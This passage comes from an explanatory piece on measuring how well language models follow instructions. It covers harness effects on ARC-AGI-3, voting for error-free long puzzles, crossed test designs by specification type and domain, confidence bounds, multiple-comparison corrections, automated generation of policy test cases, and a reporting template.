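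Neither harness contains the solutions, so the model solved the games in both cases. The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model could use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own software. The second score is relevant to a company that will use that software, but the company can't assume that the model would score as well with other software.

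Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. Many reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score also rose steeply when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

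ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure adherence, but the effect isn't limited to games. On MAC-Bench, GPT-4o's compliance rate differed by 34 points between two agent frameworks.

Less visible software can also affect results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that the service it used to reach its graders stored earlier responses. At first, the service returned an exact copy of the stored response in 99.8% of the repeated runs, so the graders appeared perfectly consistent. The same fault in a test of pass^k would make every model look perfectly repeatable.

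### A million moves without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

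1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.
4. Each remaining reply is a vote. The software collects votes until one answer is three ahead of every other.
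5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The strategy requires no planning, because the model alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move with another disk.

On its own, the model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, at least when its replies were short. At that rate, its chance of finishing the puzzle would be practically zero. Cognizant (2025), where most of the researchers work, also reports that single models fail after hundreds of steps.

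Voting can make a perfect score much more likely. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree. The right answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the number of votes by which the winner must lead. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chances of completing the puzzle are as follows.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
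|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the votes on a move are independent, and discarding long or badly formatted replies helped make them so. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the software repaired badly formatted replies, and discarding them instead reduced it.

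One move still needed 18 votes. Several replies misread the list of disks on a peg and took disk 14 to be on top when disk 2 was. Two of the competing answers contained the same illegal move but gave different positions afterwards, so the software counted their votes separately.

The perfect score is a result of the whole system. The model itself could get about a thousand moves in a million wrong, and give any number of badly formatted replies, because the software removes them, much as the checker loop did for SysMLv2. The score also comes from a single run. If each complete puzzle counts as one trial, one success gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The reason to expect another success is the calculation above, which depends on the error rate for single moves and on the votes being independent.

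### Why voting fails on some shorter puzzles

The method needs a task that divides into known steps. Someone has to supply the strategy, and a short description of the current position must contain everything needed to choose the next move. Each step needs one correct answer in a fixed form, so that software can tell whether two votes agree. Most importantly, the right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three lowers its success rate on that step to 23%.

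In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They also gave the model the strategy and asked for one move per call. These are the shares of runs in which GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, completed the puzzle.

| Pieces per side | Moves needed | One vote per move | Lead of three votes | With look-ahead |
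|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting failed completely with 15 pieces per side but succeeded in 96% of runs with 16, so the puzzle's length can't explain the failure. In the version with 15 pieces, the model gave a wrong answer more than half the time on a few moves, while its error rate on most others was close to zero. More votes can't correct that, just as majority voting didn't fix the failures with 2/7 on the golf ball problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, error rates were low on every move the researchers checked. *A model of errors in transformers* also found that models' declining accuracy on longer versions of that puzzle is consistent with small random errors adding up.

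The look-ahead method in the last column first collects several votes on the next move. If the votes differ, it prompts the model for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote on the move in question. Planning further ahead often exposes a mistake that isn't apparent from one move alone. Different models also largely found different moves hard, so votes from several models might help too. Unlike Meyerson and colleagues, Pushkin and Abbé didn't discard suspicious replies, and it is unclear whether doing so would have made a difference.

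The company in the JSON example could remove most random errors in its order numbers by voting, because two copies of the same number match exactly. But if a message contains two order numbers and the model consistently picks the wrong one, voting would still return the wrong number. Voting is harder for the description of the problem, because two good descriptions rarely use the same words, and the company would need another grader to decide whether they mean the same thing.

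## How can an evaluation test adherence across types and domains?

Suppose the company in the JSON example plans ten uses for its model, including customer support, travel bookings and patients' questions. Its written rules for these uses contain all six types of specification. Testing the types and uses together requires considerable planning before the first run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, also places defining objectives before running the evaluation and reporting results.

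### From a claim to a grid

The tester first writes down the claim and the highest failure rate the company could tolerate, because these determine how many cases the test needs. To claim that the model fails at most 1% of cases on average over all ten uses, the tester needs 299 independent cases without a failure. To claim that it fails at most 5% of cases for every type in every use, the tester needs 59 such cases for each combination of type and use, or 3,540 in total.

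The tester then defines the population by listing the company's requirements for each use, sorting them by type, and drawing requests at random from real messages where these exist. Crossing the six types with the ten uses gives a grid of 60 cells.

A smaller plan would test all six types in customer support but only the JSON format in the other nine uses, for a total of 15 cells. It can't detect a failure that occurs only when one of the other five types is combined with one of those nine uses. For example, the model might follow ordered steps in customer support and produce valid JSON for travel bookings, yet skip a step when a booking has to follow a procedure.

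The results apply only to these ten uses, unless the company drew them at random from a longer list.

### Keeping whole types and domains out of development

While preparing the system, the company will adjust the prompt and perhaps choose between models. To learn whether the results carry over, the tester sets aside some types and domains that nobody uses for those decisions. Setting aside individual cases isn't enough, because other cases of the same kind would still guide development. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) applies this separation to training agents. Because few public environments exist, each agent trains in one and is tested in the others.

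Suppose the tester reserves two types and three domains, and runs ten cases in each of the 60 cells. If the model passes every case, the results support four claims.

| Cells | Number of cells | Cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and domain both used in development | 28 | 280 | 1.1% |
| Familiar type, new domain | 12 | 120 | 2.5% |
| New type, familiar domain | 14 | 140 | 2.1% |
| Type and domain both new | 6 | 60 | 4.9% |

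Only the last row tests new types in new domains, and it has the fewest cases. Its six cells contain only two types, so they provide little evidence about types in general.

The company can keep cases out of its own development, but it can't know what the model's developer trained on. Kaur therefore recommends test sets that independent bodies keep under controlled access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started such a programme in July 2026, using test data that developers can't see in advance, although it will initially cover models that process images as well as text. Once the company changes its prompt because of a failure in a reserved cell, that cell can no longer serve as a held-out test.

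### Matching difficulty between cells

If the travel cases contain five rules each and the support cases two, a lower score in travel is weak evidence that the domain affects adherence. The tester can keep the number of rules and the length of the request constant, and word each rule the same way wherever that makes sense. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), for example, prompts with and without an assigned role end with identical constraint sentences, which never mention the role.

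The tester can also run a few other models on the draft cases and revise the cells where all of them do unusually badly. But if ordered procedures are hard for every current model, making those cases easier hides a real weakness. Matched cases are suitable for comparing cells or models, but a tester who also wants to estimate the failure rate in use needs a second set, made up of real requests at their natural difficulty.

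### Other wordings, repeated runs and known violations

The ten cases in a cell should be ten separate requests instead of ten versions of one template. Cousin prompts and repeated runs are in addition to these ten. For example, the tester could pick one request from each cell, write five more wordings of it, and run the original wording five more times. These 600 extra runs don't count as new independent cases. If the model passes all six wordings of all 60 requests, the upper bound on the share of requests with at least one failing wording is 4.9%.

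Evaluators need to test the grader before using it to score responses. Guo and Wolfe wrote hypothetical responses to each of their prompts, had people label them as compliant or noncompliant, and checked whether the grader's labels matched. When the labels differed, they reviewed the response again to find out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of outdated documents, usefully pairs each faulty item with a similar one that has no fault, so a judge that objects to everything gains no advantage. It counts a detection only if the judge gives the right reason. For the company's test, if a grader catches all of 59 known violations of one type, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of such violations. Testing six types this way takes 354 violating responses.

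### Fixing the analysis before the results arrive

Before the main runs, the tester records the cells, the number of cases, the tolerable failure rates, the weights and the rules for reaching a verdict. Kaur wants evaluators to register such decisions publicly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* used a less demanding method, storing its plan in a private repository after a pilot study, shortly before the main runs. The researchers later added two conditions before seeing any results, and recorded the change.

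The plan should also separate the tests that will decide the outcome from all other analyses. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) fixed a list of 24 tests in advance and labelled every other analysis exploratory. Its 2,000 decisions came from 400 cases with five decisions each, so it calculated margins of error by resampling whole cases.

### What 600 cases can show

Suppose the company can pay for 600 cases. It could run them all in the cell for JSON replies in customer support, or run ten in each of the 60 cells. The table gives the 95% upper bounds on the failure rate if the model passes every case and the cases are independent.

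| Failure rate | All 600 in one cell | Ten in each of 60 cells |
|---|---|---|
| JSON replies in customer support | 0.5% | 26% |
| Average over all 60 cells | No useful bound | 0.5% |
| Each type, averaged over ten domains | No useful bound | 3.0% |
| Each domain, averaged over six types | No useful bound | 4.9% |
| Each single cell | No bound for the other 59 | 26% |

The 0.5% figure for the average failure rate holds even if some cells are much worse than others. Every cell could fail 0.5% of the time, or one cell could fail 30% of the time and the rest never. If the cases are spread evenly across the cells, the model would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 600 in the first situation and a 2.8% chance in the second, so the test is more likely to reveal failures when they are concentrated in one cell.

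The next table gives the probability of seeing at least one failure, assuming that the tester chose the first design's single cell at random.

| Where the model fails | All 600 in one cell | Ten in each of 60 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time in one cell, never elsewhere | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 5% of the time in one cell, never elsewhere | 1.7% | 40% |
| 5% of the time in every cell of one type | 17% | 99.4% |
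| 0.5% of the time in every cell | 95% | 95% |

Spreading the cases across types and domains works as well as testing a single combination when failures are spread evenly, and much better when they are concentrated. But it measures performance on any one combination less precisely. A company that will only use the model for JSON replies in customer support should put all 600 cases there.

As with the ten templates, the bounds depend on whether the cases are independent. If the ten cases in a cell always pass or fail together, the test has only 60 independent units, and the bounds rise to 4.9% for the average, 26% for each type, 39% for each domain and 95% for each cell.

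### A second stage of sampling

Ten cases per cell are enough to notice a serious weakness but not to measure it. The company could therefore set aside money for another 300 cases and decide after the first stage where to use them. It should choose the rule for that decision in advance.

Suppose that in the first stage the model fails three of ten cases where a travel booking has to follow a procedure, and one of ten where a customer asks it to ignore the refund rule. It passes everything else, including the ten cases that test the ban on giving patients a diagnosis. In the second stage, the tester draws 100 new cases for each of these three cells. The tester chooses the first two because the model failed some of their cases, and the third because a violation could injure someone. If the model had passed every case in the first stage, the tester could choose cells only by how much harm a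 violation might do.

The first stage alone gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, because every cell had the same number of cases. It had four failures in 600 cases, or 0.7%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 1.7%. If the second stage adds 24 failures in 300 cases, pooling the two stages gives 3.1%, which mainly reflects the tester's choice of cells. The second stage is for judging the three cells.

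Statisticians also use second stages to make an average more precise. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, samples each cell in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. A cell with ten passes has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the rule, applied literally, would give it no new cases. One remedy is to add an imaginary pass and an imaginary failure to every cell before calculating the standard deviation. A cell with three failures in ten then gets about 1.7 times as many new cases as an equally large cell with no failures in ten.

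*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) addresses the same problem with a method that draws a random plausible variance for each group, using a wider range where the variance is less certain. It then samples next from the group where another case would help most. In a test on online comments, this reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal sampling. Simpler rules that relied on estimates from a small first stage could do more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier work in which a small pilot made such a rule less efficient than equal sampling. A company that only wants an average therefore loses little by sampling every cell equally. The stronger reason for a second stage is to test doubtful or dangerous cells further.

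### Kept, broken or undetermined

The company must now decide whether each cell meets its limit, such as a failure rate of at most 5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses three verdicts to judge rules for setting decision thresholds. These verdicts can be adapted to cells, where they depend on the 95% interval for the failure rate.

- Kept: the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- Broken: the whole interval is above the limit.
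- Undetermined: the interval contains values on both sides.

The interval is two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bounds in the earlier tables. These are the verdicts for the invented results, with a limit of 5%.

| Cell | Failures | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell with ten passes | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Undetermined |
| Ban on diagnoses, second stage | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | Kept |
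| Refund rule, second stage | 4 of 100 | 1.1% to 9.9% | Undetermined |
| Travel procedures, second stage | 20 of 100 | 12.7% to 29.2% | Broken |

A cell needs 72 passes without a failure to get the verdict "kept" at this limit. All cells with a perfect score after the first stage are therefore undetermined, and the report should label them that way instead of listing 58 successes.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a test of a model that chooses among given options, treats doubtful results differently. It also requires the whole interval to be on the safe side for a pass, but it counts a result as a failure whenever the observed value is on the wrong side. Under that rule, a cell with a 5% limit would fail after one failure in ten trials, so a cell with an acceptable true failure rate of 3% would fail 26% of the time. Such a strict rule may suit a safety boundary, where wrongly approving a cell is far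 worse than checking it again.

### Correcting for 60 verdicts

With 60 cells, some will look bad by chance. Without a correction, three failures in ten are enough to call a cell broken at a 5% limit. If every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 5%, there would be a 50% chance that at least one had three or more failures and was wrongly called broken.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of verdicts. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), a study of software changes, applied it to 45 intervals, using a confidence level of 99.89% for each. For 60 cells the level is 99.92%, and the tester must see five failures in a cell of ten cases before calling it broken.

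Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against any false verdict. It ranks the cells by the strength of the evidence, then tests the strongest at 5% divided by 60, the next at 5% divided by 59, and so on. It stops at the first cell that doesn't qualify. Such corrections can change a conclusion. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one threshold rule seemed to allow more automatic decisions than another in four of 24 comparisons, but none of these differences remained significant after Holm's correction.

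The second stage reduces this problem because the tester used the old results to choose three cells and judges them only on new results, so the correction covers three verdicts instead of 60. It raises the upper end of the interval for the ban on diagnoses from 3.6% to 4.7%, which is still below 5%, and none of the three verdicts changes.

If the model passes all 600 cases, the tester can put an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate of the worst cell, whichever one it is, without correcting for the number of cells. If any cell had a higher failure rate, the model would pass all ten of that cell's cases less than 5% of the time, and it would pass the whole test even less often.

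### Average, worst cell or weighted score

An average over equally weighted cells makes models easy to compare, but it depends on how the tester divided the grid. Splitting customer support into three domains would raise its share of the average from 10% to 25%.

The worst cell matters when failures there are unacceptable however rarely the case occurs, as with a safety boundary, and an average can easily hide it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives an example with languages in place of domains. It set a confidence threshold on English requests so that a commercial model would be at least 95% accurate on the requests it decided alone. In all 51 other versions of the test, most of them in other languages, the model's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy on average, but the 95% target held in only eight. When reporting a worst cell, the tester should give its result on new cases,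 because the cell that looks worst in the first stage looks that way partly through bad luck.

To predict how many failures users will meet, the tester weights each cell by its share of actual use, as given by the operational profile. Suppose JSON replies in customer support make up 80% of use, and the other 59 cells share the remaining 20% equally. After ten passes in every cell, the upper bound on the weighted failure rate is about 21%, compared with 0.5% for equal weights, because only ten of the 600 cases test JSON replies in customer support.

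A company that plans to report a weighted score should give the common cells more cases from the start. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's reported confidence, and the groups were very unequal in size. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when the checks were proportional to group size.

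If few patients ask for a diagnosis, the ban on diagnoses would barely affect a score weighted by frequency alone. A sensible report gives the weighted score for planning and separately lists the cells where a single failure could do serious harm.

### Building test cases from a written policy

Writing 600 good cases by hand is slow, and cases for policies take especially long because the grader has to check the order of the agent's actions. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work for agents that use tools. Its software needs a written manual and a description of the tools, and it uses GPT 5.4 for the steps that require a language model.

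1. The software splits the manual into sections and records which sections refer to each other. It then samples a group of sections, favouring those that earlier cases have covered least. Combining distant sections makes the case harder.
2. The language model writes a concrete scenario, such as an employee's request for a monitor that is in stock.
3. It writes checks on the agent's tool calls. In this scenario, the agent has to look at the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor, and it must not create a purchase order.
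4. Separately, the language model describes the rules of the same sections as a world model, which states when each tool is allowed and what changes after its use.
5. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, looks for contradictions. It searches for a sequence of calls that satisfies the checks but breaks the world model, which may mean that a check is missing. It also searches for a sequence that the world model allows but a single check rejects, which may mean that the check is too strict.
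6. The language model judges which side is wrong and proposes a repair. After at most five rounds, people can review the cases that still contain a contradiction.

The cross-check is valuable because one faulty check can make a perfect score meaningless or impossible. But the same language model writes both the checks and the world model, so it could misread the manual the same way in both, and the solver would then find no contradiction. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed automatic validation and found no such error.

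The software generated 703 cases from six manuals, and 285 of them (41%) made it into the benchmark. The share was 71% for the airline policy from τ²-bench, but 26% for a cabin safety manual with 16,644 words and 148 tools. Anand and colleagues did not review the unresolved cases, although they expect review or more rounds of repair would save some. If the discarded cases tend to involve the more complicated or ambiguous rules, the benchmark is easier than the manuals, and a perfect score would show adherence only to the rules the software could convert.

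The six models tested scored far from perfect. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that the agent never made, including calls that an ordering rule depended on. Checking each requirement separately helps find the cause of a failure, which a single pass-or-fail result for the whole task doesn't reveal.

MANTRA covers only part of the company's grid. It can check that an agent verified a customer's identity before paying a refund, because both actions are tool calls. It can't check that a reply explains the delay, stays under 150 words or avoids a diagnosis. The solver only checked sequences of up to 16 calls, so it could miss contradictions that appear only in longer ones. All the manuals were in English. Anand and colleagues state that the method doesn't formally certify compliance with the original document.

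### What the crossed design costs

The main drawback of dividing a test by type and domain is that each combination gets few cases. Ten cases without a failure leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and reducing that to 5% for every combination takes almost six times as many cases. Statistical models that analyse all the combinations together can help, but only if there are some failures. NIST applied one such method, generalized linear mixed models, to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

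Crossing every type with every domain also produces unrealistic combinations, such as answering a patient's question in temporal logic. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* replaces constraints that don't suit a task and removes combinations that conflict. This keeps the cases sensible, but replacing a constraint changes what the combination tests. It is more transparent to leave unrealistic combinations untested and exclude them from the claim. Conflicts that occur in real use, such as a required order number that belongs to someone else, should stay in the test with an agreed answer.

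Grading can cost more than generating the model's responses. A program can grade format cells, but content cells may need human graders. To get the most precise average from a fixed budget, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's share of the cases by the square root of its cost per case. If a human verdict costs 25 times as much as a program's, a content cell should get a fifth as many cases as a similar format cell.

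Using a language model as the grader doesn't always save human work, because people have to measure its errors first. Choi and colleagues compared how many human labels this takes with how many it takes to check the answers directly, at the same precision. Measuring the grader's errors took fewer labels in only six of 56 pairings of model and grader on one set of questions, and in none on another set that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the grader would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. When most answers are right, a grader can agree with people most of the time by accepting nearly everything. These comparisons don't count the extra work of finding enough wrong answers, which would be greatest for a model that almost never fails.

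### A report on the JSON test

Kaur provides a reporting template for safety tests in which no harmful output occurred. A review of nine public documents about leading models found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other.

The version below is shorter and adapted to adherence. It keeps Kaur's request for a positive control, which here is a model known to break the rule. That model is run on the same cases to show that the test can detect failures. The entries describe the company's original 100-message test.

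| Field | Entry for the JSON test |
|---|---|
| Claim and tolerable failure rate | Not fixed before the test |
| Cells covered | One of 60: format, customer support |
| Source of the cases | Ten invented templates, each with ten pairs of name and order number |
| Cases and failures | 100 messages, 0 failures |
| Runs per prompt | One |
| Other wordings of the instruction | None |
| Correlation within templates | Unknown, could be as high as 1 |
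| Effective sample size | Between 10 and 100 |
| 95% upper bound, same ten templates | 3.0%, if the names and numbers are random |
| 95% upper bound, all support messages | None; 26% if the templates had been a random sample |
| Grader | Program that checks the JSON and the three fields, but not the values |
| Grader tested on known violations | No |
| Positive control | None |
| Types and domains kept out of development | None |
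| Harness | Instruction in the prompt, no software that forces valid JSON |
| Claim supported | Replies to new messages from these templates have the right format at least 97% of the time |

The company could improve several entries with little effort. It could test the grader on a few dozen faulty replies in minutes and use a weaker model as the positive control. It could also replace the invented messages with 100 randomly drawn customer messages without adding runs. Another perfect score would then give an upper bound of 3.0% on the failure rate for all support messages of the kind sampled.
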